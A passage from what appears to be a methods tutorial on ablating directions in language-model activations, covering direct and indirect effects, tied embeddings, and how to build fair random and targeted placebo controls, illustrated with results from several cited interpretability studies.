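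where $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta m_k$ are the changes in what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $k$ add. The sum is the indirect effect. Attention can contribute to it by attending to different positions, or by copying different information from the same ones. A feed-forward block can contribute because some of its units respond only when their input passes a threshold.

Suppose a later unit adds $(h\cdot v - 2)$ times the vector (1, 0, 0) when $h\cdot v$ is above 2, and nothing otherwise. In the example it adds (1.2, 0, 0), which raises the brand's logit by 1.2. If $v is fully removed, the unit adds nothing, so the brand's logit falls by 1.2 indirectly as well as 3.2 directly. Removing half of $v$ reduces $h\cdot v$ to 1.6, which is also below the threshold, so the direct loss is half as large but the indirect loss is still 1.2. Indirect effects therefore need not be proportional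 to the strength of the removal, and a researcher has to run the rest of the model to measure them because they can't be inferred from the formula.

The effect also depends on the token position where the direction is removed. The unembedding predicts the next token from the vector at the final position alone, so removing a direction at "running", in the middle of a prompt, can affect that prediction only through attention.

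Li and Janson traced such a route in GPT-2-XL in an experiment on factual recall. In prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they replaced the input token embeddings of the subject ("Eiffel Tower") with an optimised constant. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%. They then restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time to find where the missing information normally arrives. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the best window of attention layers recovered only 20.2%, so the replacement value affected how clearly the route stood out.

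A researcher can separate the two effects in a brand experiment by computing the direct effect from the formula and subtracting it from the measured change. The researcher can also hold the outputs of all later blocks at their original values, so that only the direct effect remains. Usage of these terms varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the entire change in the output caused by replacing a component's activation with its value from another input, including the part that goes straight to the logits.

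### Removal at the input, at one layer or at every layer

The residual stream is a running sum, so removing a direction at one point removes only what has been added up to that point. In an invented example, the input embedding at the final position supplies 0.5 of a direction, the blocks up to layer 10 add 2.7, and the remaining blocks add 1.8, for a total of 5.0. If the blocks still add the same amounts after the removal, removing the direction at the input leaves 4.5 at the end, removing it after layer 10 leaves 1.8, and removing it at every layer leaves nothing.

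After removal at the input or at a single layer, later blocks can restore the direction, for instance from the rest of the token's row or from neighbouring words, and so partly compensate for the loss. Removal at every layer closes off that possibility. The researcher can subtract the direction after each block has written, or edit the model so that no block can write it, by replacing every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream with

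$$W_{\text{out}}' = (I - vv^\top)\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The input embeddings and any constant terms need the same treatment. *The Pain Axis* used an edit of this kind. The edit affects every layer, so it relies on the information lying along the same direction throughout the model. It also deletes anything else that uses that direction at any layer. A large effect shows that some layer needed the direction, but not which one.

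Guda's experiments suggest that the effect can depend on depth, though they altered a very large part of the stream instead of one direction. In ten models, Guda left a small set of high-variance directions intact and halved the stream's component in the rest, about 99% of the dimensions, during a single pass at the start of the answer. This changed the answer's first token for 12.4% of prompts when done at about 12% of the model's depth, and for 28.5% at about 70% depth. But the later intervention also left more answers completely unchanged over 64 tokens, 47.4% against 38.8%.

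A researcher also has to decide whether to keep removing the direction while the model writes its answer. For the first token of a brand name, removing it while the model processes the prompt is enough. If the name has several tokens, the researcher must also remove the direction as the model processes each of them, or the model will produce the later tokens with the removal only partly in effect.

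### When the input and output embeddings share weights

The running shoe prompt contains no brand-name token, so the model doesn't look up the input row for "Brooks" before it produces the first token of the answer. In a model with separate input and output matrices, such as Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, editing that row therefore cannot affect the first token. But some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2, use one matrix for both purposes. In these models, the row that represents "Brooks" as an input is also the row $w$ that gives "Brooks" its score as an output.

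Removing $v$ from this row gives $w' = w - (w\cdot v)v$, and the new logit is

$$w'\cdot h = w\cdot h - (w\cdot v)(h\cdot v).$$

The change equals the direct effect of removing $v$ from the final vector. In the three-dimensional example, editing only the brand's row lowers its logit from 4.5 to 1.3 and leaves the generic word at 3.5. The brand's two-way probability falls from 0.73 to 0.10, although no vector inside the model has changed. The edit changes only how the model scores one word, but a researcher who believed they were editing only the inputs might take this large effect as evidence that the model's reasoning about brands depends on $v$.

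Editing every row of a shared matrix has the same effect on the output side as removing $v$ from the final vector after normalisation. Centring the edit adds the same amount, $(\mu\cdot v)(h\cdot v)$, to every token's logit, so it makes no difference on the output side. On the input side, centred and plain edits can have different effects.

Researchers can test input embeddings alone by giving the model a separate copy of the matrix for its inputs and editing only that copy, or by changing the vectors after the model has looked them up. They can check that the edit is isolated by editing the row of a token that does not occur in the prompt. If any next-token probability changes, the edit has reached the output side.

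### Leading components and the winning token

Researchers often remove the first few principal components, the main axes along which a model's internal activations vary from prompt to prompt. Guda's measurements suggest that this will usually have little direct effect on the model's top prediction. For each prompt, Guda measured the angle between these axes and the unembedding row of the token that the model was about to predict. An angle of 90° would mean no overlap. In ten instruction-tuned models, the average over all layers was 83.8° for short questions with one-word answers, 86.7° for story openings and 85.8° for a mixed set with code, mathematics and several languages. At the last layer the angles were smaller, about 73°, 82° and 81°.

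Guda interprets this as a sign that models keep most of their variation away from the readout direction so that it doesn't disturb the choice of token. The angles alone are weak evidence for that, because random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, typically about 89° from any given axis. Guda also did not repeat the analysis with a random direction or a runner-up token's direction as the reference.

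The angles enter the direct-effect formula through $w\cdot v$, which is the cosine of the angle when the row has length one. The cosine is 0.10 at 84° and 0.05 at 87°, so removing one unit of such a component changes the winning token's logit by about 0.1 or less. The other factor, $h\cdot v$, can be large for a leading component. Removing 20 units at 84° would change the logit by about 2, enough to change which token wins in many close cases. A removal can also raise another token's logit, an effect that the angle to the winning token's row doesn't measure.

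Indirect effects can be large even where the direct effect on the winner is absent. Guda selected the 12 directions of highest variance after removing the prediction direction, so that they were perpendicular to it, and scrambled the activations within them by a fixed rotation at about 70% of the model's depth. The first token of the answer changed for 64% of the story openings. The change must have come from later layers or from the scores of rival tokens. (A rotation keeps the amount of activity and alters its content, so it is a different intervention from a removal.)

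When Guda halved the vector's component along the winning token's own direction, about an eighth of the way through the model, the output distribution shifted by only 0.001 nats on average, a tenth of the shift from halving the high-variance directions. In a plainer account of the work, Guda explains that the winning token's row is a reference for measurement, not a place where the model stores the answer. A token wins by scoring higher than thousands of others, which depends on how the vector relates to all their rows.

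Before removing a leading component in the running shoe case, a researcher can therefore compute $w\cdot v$ for "Brooks" and "Nike" and predict the direct change in the gap between them. If the predicted change is −0.1 and the measured change is −2, nearly all of the effect came through later layers or normalisation, and the component's closeness to either brand's row explains almost none of the change.

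## Why is a random placebo needed, and how is a fair one made?

A random placebo tests whether removing an arbitrary direction would lower the probability of "Brooks" as much as removing the target does. If it would, the drop is not evidence that the model uses what the target represents.

Elazar and colleagues noted early on, in their experiments on BERT, that any change to a representation may lower performance, even if it removes nothing the task needs. Their control, called Rand, deleted as many random directions as the target ablation did. If Rand did less damage, they concluded that the target directions were important for the task. If it did as much or more, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the property.

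The control greatly changed how some of the results should be interpreted. Removing fine-grained part of speech took out 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting 585 random directions lowered it to 56%, so nearly half of the drop can occur without targeting grammar. Removing named-entity labels (person, place and so on) took out 133 directions and lowered accuracy from 94% to 83%. Deleting 133 random directions lowered it only to 93%, so a larger share of this smaller drop was specific to the information removed.

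A random placebo cannot show that the damage came from the property itself, because the removed directions may also carry other information correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by attaching the true label to each damaged vector, retraining the later layers, and measuring whether accuracy recovered. It returned to at least 92% for five of the six properties, but only to 74% for the grammatical relations between words, so removing those relations had also deleted other information. These figures slightly overstate the recovery, since retraining adds 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed. Targeted placebos, covered in the next section, address the same problem without retraining.

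### Drawing, removing and counting

To draw a random direction, the researcher fills a vector $g$ with $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, and divides it by its length:

$$r = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

This gives every direction in the space the same chance of being chosen. Other ways of drawing the numbers can favor some directions. For example, if the numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, they are all positive, and any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A hundred such placebos would all point in similar directions.

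The placebo removal has to use the same layers, token positions, strength and kind of replacement value as the target ablation. If the target ablation removes one direction at all layers, each placebo should remove the same random direction at all layers. If a placebo used a new direction at every layer, later blocks could write back what an earlier removal had taken out.

Each random direction should also stay the same for all prompts. If the researcher draws a new one for each of 200 prompts and averages the effects, the average mixes 200 directions, so it varies much less between repetitions than the effect of a single direction does. The placebo distribution is then too narrow, and the target, which is a single direction, looks more unusual than it is.

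After $m$ placebos, the researcher counts the number $b$ whose effect is at least as extreme as the target's, and computes

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If the target were just another random draw, its effect would be equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ effects, and the formula follows from this. The added ones count the target itself. Without them, a target that beat every placebo would get $p = 0$, which no finite number of draws can justify. Zhao uses the same formula for tests with shuffled labels, where the smallest possible value with 200 shuffles was 1/201, or about 0.005.

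Suppose removing the "specialist brand" direction lowers the average probability of "Brooks" by 25 percentage points, and 3 of 99 random directions lower it by at least as much. Then $p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04$. The researcher must decide beforehand whether "extreme" means a large fall or a large change in either direction. Any selection applied to the target must also be applied to the placebos. If the researcher tried the target at 32 layers and kept the layer with the largest effect on the test prompts, each placebo should also be tried at those 32 layers and scored at the one where its effect is largest.

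### A random direction removes very little

A small $p$ shows that the target's effect is unusual among random directions. This may be only because ablating a principal component or a fitted direction usually removes far more from the vectors than ablating a random direction does.

The variance of a set of vectors along a direction $r$ is $r^\top C r$, where $C$ is their covariance matrix. Averaged over all random directions, $rr^\top$ equals $I/d$, so

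$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r^\top C r\,] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{d}.$$

The trace of the covariance matrix $C$ is the total variance, so ablating a random direction in $d$ dimensions removes exactly $1/d of the variance on average, whatever the shape of the data. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.024%. Ablating a component that holds 5% of the variance removes about 205 times as much, and the typical change to a vector is about 14 times as large, because variance is a squared quantity.

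Drawing more random directions doesn't produce a placebo that removes as much variance as a leading component. Suppose ten leading components hold 5% of the variance each and the other 4,086 share the rest equally. The share that a random direction removes then has a standard deviation of only about 22% of its average. A leading component holds about 205 times that average, and no feasible number of draws would include a direction that comes close. Because every placebo removes so little variance, removing a high-variance target can have a larger effect than all of them, even if the target carries no information about brands.

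Zhao measured this difference in five sets of vectors. The directions fitted to the state-of-mind scores accounted for between 1.63% of the variance (in the embedding model MiniLM) and 4.82% (in the residual stream of the chat model). Random directions accounted for 0.049% to 0.259% on average, and none of the 500 drawn for each set accounted for as much as the fitted direction. The ends of that range match $1/d$ for the chat model's 2,048 dimensions and MiniLM's 384. If these are the averages for those two models, the fitted direction removed about six times as much variance as a random one in MiniLM, and nearly 100 times as much in the chat model.

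Zhao's permuted-label control has a milder form of the same weakness. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores barely affected the regression, lowering the variation it explained in the chat model from 78.1% to 77.6%. But the shuffled directions held much less variance than the real one, which held 4.82%. The control therefore rules out the idea that removing any fitted direction harms the regression, but it doesn't show how much harm removing a meaningless direction with as much variance as the real one would do.

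### Making the placebo as large as the target

The oldest way to make a random placebo fair is to match its rank, the number of independent directions removed, to that of the target ablation, as Elazar and colleagues did. Matching rank is necessary when the target ablation removes several directions, but it doesn't equalise the variance removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted 264 random directions, about a third of BERT's dimensions, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.7%. Deleting the 264 directions for coarse part of speech lowered it by 32 points. Part of that difference may arise because the two deletions removed different amounts of variance.

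The comparison stops working at very high rank. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, and their procedure counted 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the space has dimensions. Removing either the target directions or random ones left nothing of the vectors, so accuracy fell from 57% to 4.67% in both cases.

The researcher could remove more random directions until their total variance matches that of the ablated direction. Removing 5% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions takes about 205 random directions. But 205 small losses spread over the whole space are a different kind of damage from one large loss in a single direction, so this placebo matches the ablation in variance but not in rank.

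A single direction can match both. Let $a$ be a random direction in the space that the leading components span, and $b$ a random direction in the space of all the others. Their mixture

$$r = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; b$$

has length one. Principal components don't covary with each other, so its variance is $s = s_a\cos^2\theta + s_b\sin^2\theta$, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the variances along $a$ and $b$. Solving for the angle gives

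$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{s - s_b}{s_a - s_b}.$$

If the target accounts for 3% of the variance, $a$ for 4% and $b$ for 0.02%, then $\cos^2\theta$ is about 0.75. New draws of $a$ and $b$ give new placebos, all with the same share of the variance as the target. The method works whenever the target's share lies between those of $b$ and $a$.

Drawing the placebo entirely inside the leading-component subspace is simpler. The researcher puts the first $k$ components in the columns of a matrix $U_k$, draws a vector $g$ of $k$ normal numbers, and uses $r = U_k g / \lVert g \rVert$. If ten components together hold 40% of the variance, a random direction in their span holds 4% on average. In such a small space, though, the placebos overlap with the target. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages $1/k$, which is negligible for $k = 4{,}096$ but 10% for $k = 10$. Subtracting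 each draw's projection onto the target before scaling the draw to length one removes the overlap.

Variance is the right quantity to match for centred removal. Plain removal also deletes the mean's component along the direction, so the quantity to match is then the average of $(h\cdot v)^2$, the squared size of the change. A researcher can match this exactly, for every vector, by subtracting the target's amount along a random direction:

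$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,r.$$

This moves each vector by the right distance, but it leaves $v$ almost untouched and usually lengthens the vector, whereas a removal shortens it. In the previous section's worked example, the target ablation shortens the vector from 4.58 to 3.28, while this substitute would lengthen it to 5.59 if $r$ is perpendicular to $h$. Normalisation then shrinks the logits instead of enlarging them.

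The researcher can also remove only part of the target, so that the change is about as large as the placebo's. For the component with 5% of the variance, removing it with strength $\alpha = 0.07$ changes the vectors about as much as fully removing a random direction. If "Brooks" still loses more than it does under the placebos, the amount removed can't explain the difference. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because a small removal may not push any later unit across its threshold.

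A stronger placebo is also harder to interpret. Leading components often carry real information, such as word frequency or language, so ablating a placebo made from them may change the model's answer because the model uses that information. A larger effect from ablating the target than from ablating these matched placebos is more convincing than the same result against plain random directions. But if the effects are similar, the researcher can't tell whether they come from general damage or from the loss of relevant information.

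### Two results that disagree

Recent experiments differ widely in how much effect a plain random direction has. Jalal-Kamali studied prompts to which Llama 3.3 70B sometimes responds with a clarifying question instead of an answer. He fitted a direction to this difference on half of 100 prompts, removed it at all 80 layers on the other half, and then swapped the halves. He also ran each half with a random direction.

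| Clarifying questions, out of 50 | No removal | Target removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random removals changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first split and 44 in the second, but the kind of response almost always stayed the same. Jalal-Kamali takes this as evidence that the behaviour survived a real disturbance.

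That is reasonable, but even a small disturbance can change the wording. The model always chose its most probable token, so changing one close choice can alter everything after it. Removing the random direction may have disturbed the model much less than removing the target did. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, removing a random direction typically changes a vector by about 1/90 of its length. The paper describes the two directions as having equal norm, which makes a comparison fair when a researcher adds them to the stream. Equal norms don't equalise removals, because the amount removed depends on how much of each direction the vectors contain.

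Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, got a very different result with the same type of control. They measured how often a model's reply confirmed that an earlier answer was intended, and compared the rate for the model's own answers with the rate for answers whose opening words someone else had forced. They edited the model's weights so that no block could write the target direction, and repeated the edit with ten random directions. The table gives the gap between the two rates in percentage points, over 1,085 prompts.

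| Model | No removal | Target removed | Random directions, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 (6.0 to 15.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 (3.8 to 7.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 (−4.4 to −1.8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 (14.7 to 19.9) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the target direction closed the whole gap, but removing a random direction closed about 60% of it on average, so the first result alone doesn't show that the behaviour depended entirely on the target direction. Removing random directions closed the whole gap in Qwen3-14B and widened it slightly in Gemma-3-27B. A test of general ability would not have predicted these effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, removing a random direction changed accuracy by less than one point in every model.

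The Qwen3-14B results also show why the measure has to be fixed in advance. If "extreme" means the largest fall in the gap, all ten random directions are more extreme than the target, and $p = 11/11 = 1$. If it means the gap closest to zero, the target is more extreme than all ten, and $p = 1/11 \approx 0.09$. The two rates behind the gap are more informative than their difference, because the target and the placebos closed the gap in different ways. The rates met at about 74% after the target was removed, but at 85% to 88% after a random direction was removed, because the rate for the forced answers more than doubled from 42% while the other hardly moved.

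In Qwen3-14B, ten unrelated random directions each lowered the gap by 44 to 46 points, which is oddly uniform. Any small disturbance may push this behaviour the same way, but the drop could also come from something that all the edited models share, such as rounding when the software stores the new weights. A sham edit, which runs the whole procedure with a removal strength of zero, would help to separate these possibilities, because any change it causes comes from the procedure itself. Jalal-Kamali ran this type of check in his steering experiment. At zero strength, his local copy of the model asked clarifying questions on 40% of the test prompts, close to the 42% from the hosted version he had originally evaluated.

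### Random sets of features

Some ablations remove a set of features instead of a direction. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a random set with as many features as the target set can still remove much less.

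McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by matching the placebo features to the targets on activity. They steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic and counted the responses in which the model broke off, started again and gave a better answer. This happened in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses, and in 2.8% after they removed 26 features they had linked to such corrections. For the placebo, they drew three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often as the targets, and about as strongly when active. They reused the same prompts and random seeds so that chance in token sampling would not affect the comparison. With the random sets removed, the rate was 4.2%.

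McKenzie and colleagues matched the random features to the target features by their activity on ordinary, unsteered text, so the match was weaker than it looks. During off-topic passages, the target features were 4.4 times as active as in responses without a correction. Unless the random features also became more active there, ablating the target features removed more activity than ablating the random ones in the passages that mattered most for the comparison. Measuring activity on the steered responses would give a closer match.

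In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads, neurons and features that are more active on texts that read like stories. They then had other models rate the resulting texts from 1 to 5 on three aspects of storytelling. For comparison, they averaged the results of removing ten random sets for each target set, matching only the number of components.

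The smallest effects show most clearly why a placebo is needed. Removing three attention heads from Gemma-2-2B lowered the three ratings by 0.15, 0.17 and 0.13 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Removing three random heads lowered them by 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12 points. Without that comparison, the first result would look like a small but real contribution from the heads removed.

Ablating the target features lowered the ratings far more than ablating random ones. In Gemma, the target sets lowered them by 1.27 to 1.86 points and the random sets by 0.36 to 0.44. In Llama-3.1-8B, the target sets lowered them by 1.03 to 1.53 points and the random sets by at most 0.11. Some of this difference is probably due to how often the features are active. Liu and colleagues selected features whose activity rose and fell with how story-like a text was, so these must be active fairly regularly,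 unlike most features in a sparse autoencoder.

They also left the target components in the pool from which they drew the random sets. If the targets make up a share $q$ of the pool, a random set of $n$ components contains $nq$ of them on average. That is roughly one for Llama's 1,211 target features, which are about 0.1% of the pool, and about 175 for GPT-2's 2,534 target neurons, which are 6.9%. This overlap makes the placebo more like the target set, so it tends to understate the difference between them. Researchers should exclude the targets when estimating how much damage unrelated components do, but keep them when computing $p$, which measures how unusual the target set is among all sets of its size, including those that contain targets.

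### How many draws

With the formula for $p$, the smallest possible value is 0.50 with one placebo draw, 0.25 with three, and 0.09 with ten. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. By this standard, none of the four recent comparisons above could reach 0.05 with a single target and model, however large the effect.

Some of these papers report much smaller $p$-values, but for a different question. Jalal-Kamali reports 0.004 for the first split and 0.0000076 for the second. He compared the same prompts with and without the target direction, so these values show that the change was very unlikely to be an accident of which prompts he used. Liu and colleagues also resample their prompts. Using more prompts makes such a test more sensitive, but it doesn't show how much one random direction differs from the next. Nguyen and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show that this difference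 can matter. A researcher who had drawn only one direction might have reported that a random removal leaves a gap of 15.8 points, or one of 6.0.

Researchers who generate long responses and pay for a judge to classify them have a reason to use few draws. A brand experiment can use many more, since getting the probabilities for the first token of the answer takes only one pass through the model per prompt for each direction. With 200 prompts and 199 random directions, that makes 39,800 short passes, and the smallest possible $p$ is 0.005. The researcher can then easily publish the whole placebo distribution with the target marked, so that readers can see whether the target is far beyond the most extreme draw or only just beyond it.

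## Why is a targeted placebo needed as well?

A target ablation might have a larger effect than every random placebo only because the target direction carries organised information. Removing any other direction that carries organised information might change the output just as much. Random directions can't test this, because even one with the same variance as the target is a mixture, so removing it takes a little from many features without removing any of them completely.

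A targeted placebo removes a different concept from the one being tested. Suppose that removing "specialist brand" lowers the probability of "Brooks", and that removing "formal wording" lowers it by the same amount. The answer is then sensitive to the loss of real structure, but the researcher has no evidence that it depends on the concept of specialist brands in particular.

### Real directions affect more than one property

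The rival explanation is plausible because one direction can affect several properties. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found this in the input token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models, in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They built 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. For each of 301 words, they asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then moved the word's embedding along one axis by 35% of the embedding's length, restored its original length, and asked about the other axes.

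In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call winter kind. This is an off-target effect, a change in an output that the direction was not supposed to control. Across all pairs of axes, these effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. For the most closely aligned pairs, the average effect was about 10 percentage points in the smallest model (1 billion parameters). The effects were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, but the trend was still clear.

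Kozlowski and colleagues shifted words along an axis and did not remove the axis, but overlap has a similar consequence for removal. If $a$ and $b$ are two directions of length one, removing $a$ changes the amount of $b$ in a vector:

$$h'\cdot b = h\cdot b - (h\cdot a)(a\cdot b).$$

If the "beautiful" and "kind" axes have a cosine of 0.2, removing 3 units of "beautiful" from a word also removes 0.6 units of "kind". In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but a large share were between 0.1 and 0.3. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

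A researcher who removed "beautiful" and measured how kind the model rated each word would therefore probably see a much larger effect than with any random placebo. Removing any other axis that runs from pleasant to unpleasant might have the same effect, so this result alone wouldn't show that the model judges kindness by beauty. The researcher could check by removing several such axes as targeted placebos.

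These overlaps seem to be part of what the words mean. The cosine between two axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the same two scales. When Kozlowski and colleagues rescaled the embedding space to remove such correlations, the match between the embeddings and human ratings weakened by about 20%. A placebo with no overlap may therefore be hard to find among closely related concepts.

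### How to build a targeted placebo

A targeted placebo should resemble the target in everything except its content. The matching rules for random placebos apply too, including matching the amount removed from the vectors on the test prompts. The researcher should also fit the placebo by the same method as the target, on about as many examples.

When the target is a principal component, the simplest placebo is a neighbouring component, because it holds a similar share of the variance. If the target is the sixth component and holds 2.1%, the fifth and seventh might hold 2.4% and 1.9%. Components are perpendicular, so removing a neighbour leaves the target unchanged. But PCA cannot reliably separate components with nearly equal variance, so a close neighbour may contain part of the concept that the researcher attributes to the target. A component a few places further away is safer, even though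 its variance matches less well.

When the target direction is fitted to labelled examples, the placebo can be fitted to an unrelated contrast, but that contrast has to vary among the test prompts. If the prompts are all about running shoes, a direction that distinguishes laptops from airlines would have nearly the same value for each of them. Centred removal of that direction would change almost nothing, so the effect of removing the target would look special by comparison. A contrast between formal and casual wording would be a fairer test if the prompts differ in formality.

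A placebo is especially informative when it targets a suspected confound. If specialist brands also tend to have rarer names, the researcher can fit a direction that separates rare names from common ones, using names unrelated to specialist firms. Removing this direction should not matter if the hypothesis is right. If removing it lowers the probability of "Brooks" as much as removing the target direction does, name rarity is a serious alternative explanation.

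If the target is a particular token's direction, the placebo can be an unrelated token's direction. The two tokens should be about equally common, and either both or neither should occur in the prompt. Otherwise the vectors may contain much more of one direction than of the other.

A direction fitted to shuffled labels is another option, but it can be too weak, as in Zhao's experiments, or too similar to the target, as discussed below.

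A related method assigns the right information to the wrong items. Barenholtz (2026) used it in *World Properties without World Models* to study how the language model Llama-2-7B represents places. He predicted the model's internal activations for each place name from older word vectors, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe's score for reading the place's coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect prediction. When he repeated the procedure with word vectors assigned to the wrong places, the score hardly changed from 0.88. The loss therefore depended on matching each place with its own word vector.

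One targeted placebo is rarely enough, because a direction that seems unrelated may happen to have an unusually large or small effect. Several placebos show how much the effects vary.

### Unrelated and true tokens in Minerva

In their experiment on 25 falsehoods that Minerva-7B had repeated, Davide and Collovà used the directions of the true token and an unrelated token as controls. In 18 of the 25 cases, the prompt was a question that presupposed the falsehood but was about something else, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The table also shows how many answers each removal changed without correcting them.

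| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False token (target) | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True token | 0 | 12 |

Two people judged the answers for the target and the random direction without knowing which was which. For the other two directions, Davide and Collovà searched the answers automatically for the correct name. This search tends to overcount corrections, so its counts of zero are probably reliable. However, it cannot detect answers that got worse, as three did after the target was removed.

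The true token's direction is a weaker control than Davide and Collovà suggest. They argue that it rules out an explanation by disturbance alone, because removing it changed many answers and corrected none. But removing it changed about half as many answers as removing the target did, and it had little chance of correcting an answer because that direction helps the model produce the correct name.

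In another of their tests, on 116 prompts that the model already answered correctly, removing the true token's direction made the correct answer disappear in 99 cases, while removing a random direction did so in only 3. The model still wrote a suitable sentence but failed at the name, as in "The Divine Comedy was written by an Italian author named Italian...". This is good evidence that the ablation removes a particular name and leaves the rest of the sentence largely intact. The true token's direction is therefore a poor placebo for an experiment that counts how often the correct name appears.

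The unrelated token is the better placebo, but removing its direction changed only 3 answers, fewer than removing a random direction. The vectors may have contained very little of that token's direction. The experiment therefore does not show whether removing the direction of another token prominent in the prompt would correct the answers. In the London example, the researcher could test this by removing the direction for "France".

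### Word categories against matched word sets

Barenholtz matched the placebo more closely in an experiment on GloVe word vectors. He represented each of 33,500 places by the average vector of the words in its name, and trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude, which scored 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. He then took a category of words, such as country names, and found the principal components that covered 90% of the variance among their vectors, up to a maximum of 20. He removed those components from every place's vector and trained a new probe on what remained.

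For each category, Barenholtz repeated the removal with 200 random sets of words. Each set had as many words as the category, and its words were about as common, had vectors of similar length, and were as likely to be capitalized. He removed the same number of dimensions for each set as for the category. The table gives the loss in the probe's score, with the average loss for the matched sets in brackets.

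| Category removed | Loss for latitude | Loss for longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Cardinal directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

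Ablating country names had a larger effect than ablating their matched sets for both latitude and longitude, at the 0.05 level. The region and climate categories passed this test only for latitude, and the other three categories passed it for neither coordinate.

Climate words and cultural words caused the same loss for latitude, 0.019. The sets matched to the climate words caused an average loss of 0.008, while those matched to the cultural words caused 0.020, so only the climate result is evidence of a specific effect. Capital letters may explain the difference between the matched sets, if the cultural category contains many names of languages and peoples and its matched sets therefore contain many proper nouns. A single placebo for all six categories would have hidden this difference.

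Plain random directions would also have been too weak a control, because 20 random directions out of 300 hold 6.7% of the variance of the place vectors on average, whereas the 20 dimensions for country names held 17%. Barenholtz's matched sets did not have to hold the same variance as the category either, so part of the remaining difference could come from the amount of variance removed.

The experiment measured how well a new probe could read the coordinates, so it does not show that any model's output depends on country names. The losses were also small compared with the original scores, so most of the information about location remained after Barenholtz removed the country-name dimensions.

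### Measuring outputs that should not change

A targeted placebo removes a different direction and measures the same output. The converse check removes the target direction and measures outputs that should not change. If removing "specialist brand" also changes the model's answers to arithmetic questions, either the direction affects more than its name suggests or removing it damages the model generally.

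Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this check in *Value Entanglement*, a study of whether models confuse different kinds of value. They wrote 68 sentences that each combined a good, bad or neutral act with an irrelevant object. In one, the speaker donates a kidney while a nurse wears a $25 watch. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its ratings of morality, although the objects' real prices were almost unrelated to the morality of the acts.

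Cho and colleagues then computed a morality direction as the difference between the mean activations for 48 good and 48 bad acts. Ordinary removal gave no reliable results in preliminary tests, so they used a removal strength of 2, which reverses the direction instead of removing it. They did this at one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

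For the converse check, Cho and colleagues asked the model to rate the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states and the wetness of different kinds of weather. Reversing the morality direction did not change these ratings in any consistent way. They counted a change in the value ratings as significant only if it was also larger than the changes on these control tasks.

These control tasks are fairly easy to pass. A question about the size of an animal contains no moral act, so its vectors may have only a small component along the morality direction, and reversing a small component changes little. A harder check would use the same 68 sentences and ask how large the object is. The component would then be as large as in the main experiment, but reversing it should not affect the answer.

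Cho and colleagues also reversed an economic direction, built by the same method, and found no consistent change in the economic ratings. They suggest that these ratings were already too inaccurate to become much worse. Such inaccuracy could hide a further fall in accuracy, but not a rise. The economic direction therefore works as an unplanned targeted placebo, because reversing it did not improve the ratings as reversing the morality direction did. This supports their claim that moral content had interfered with the economic ratings.

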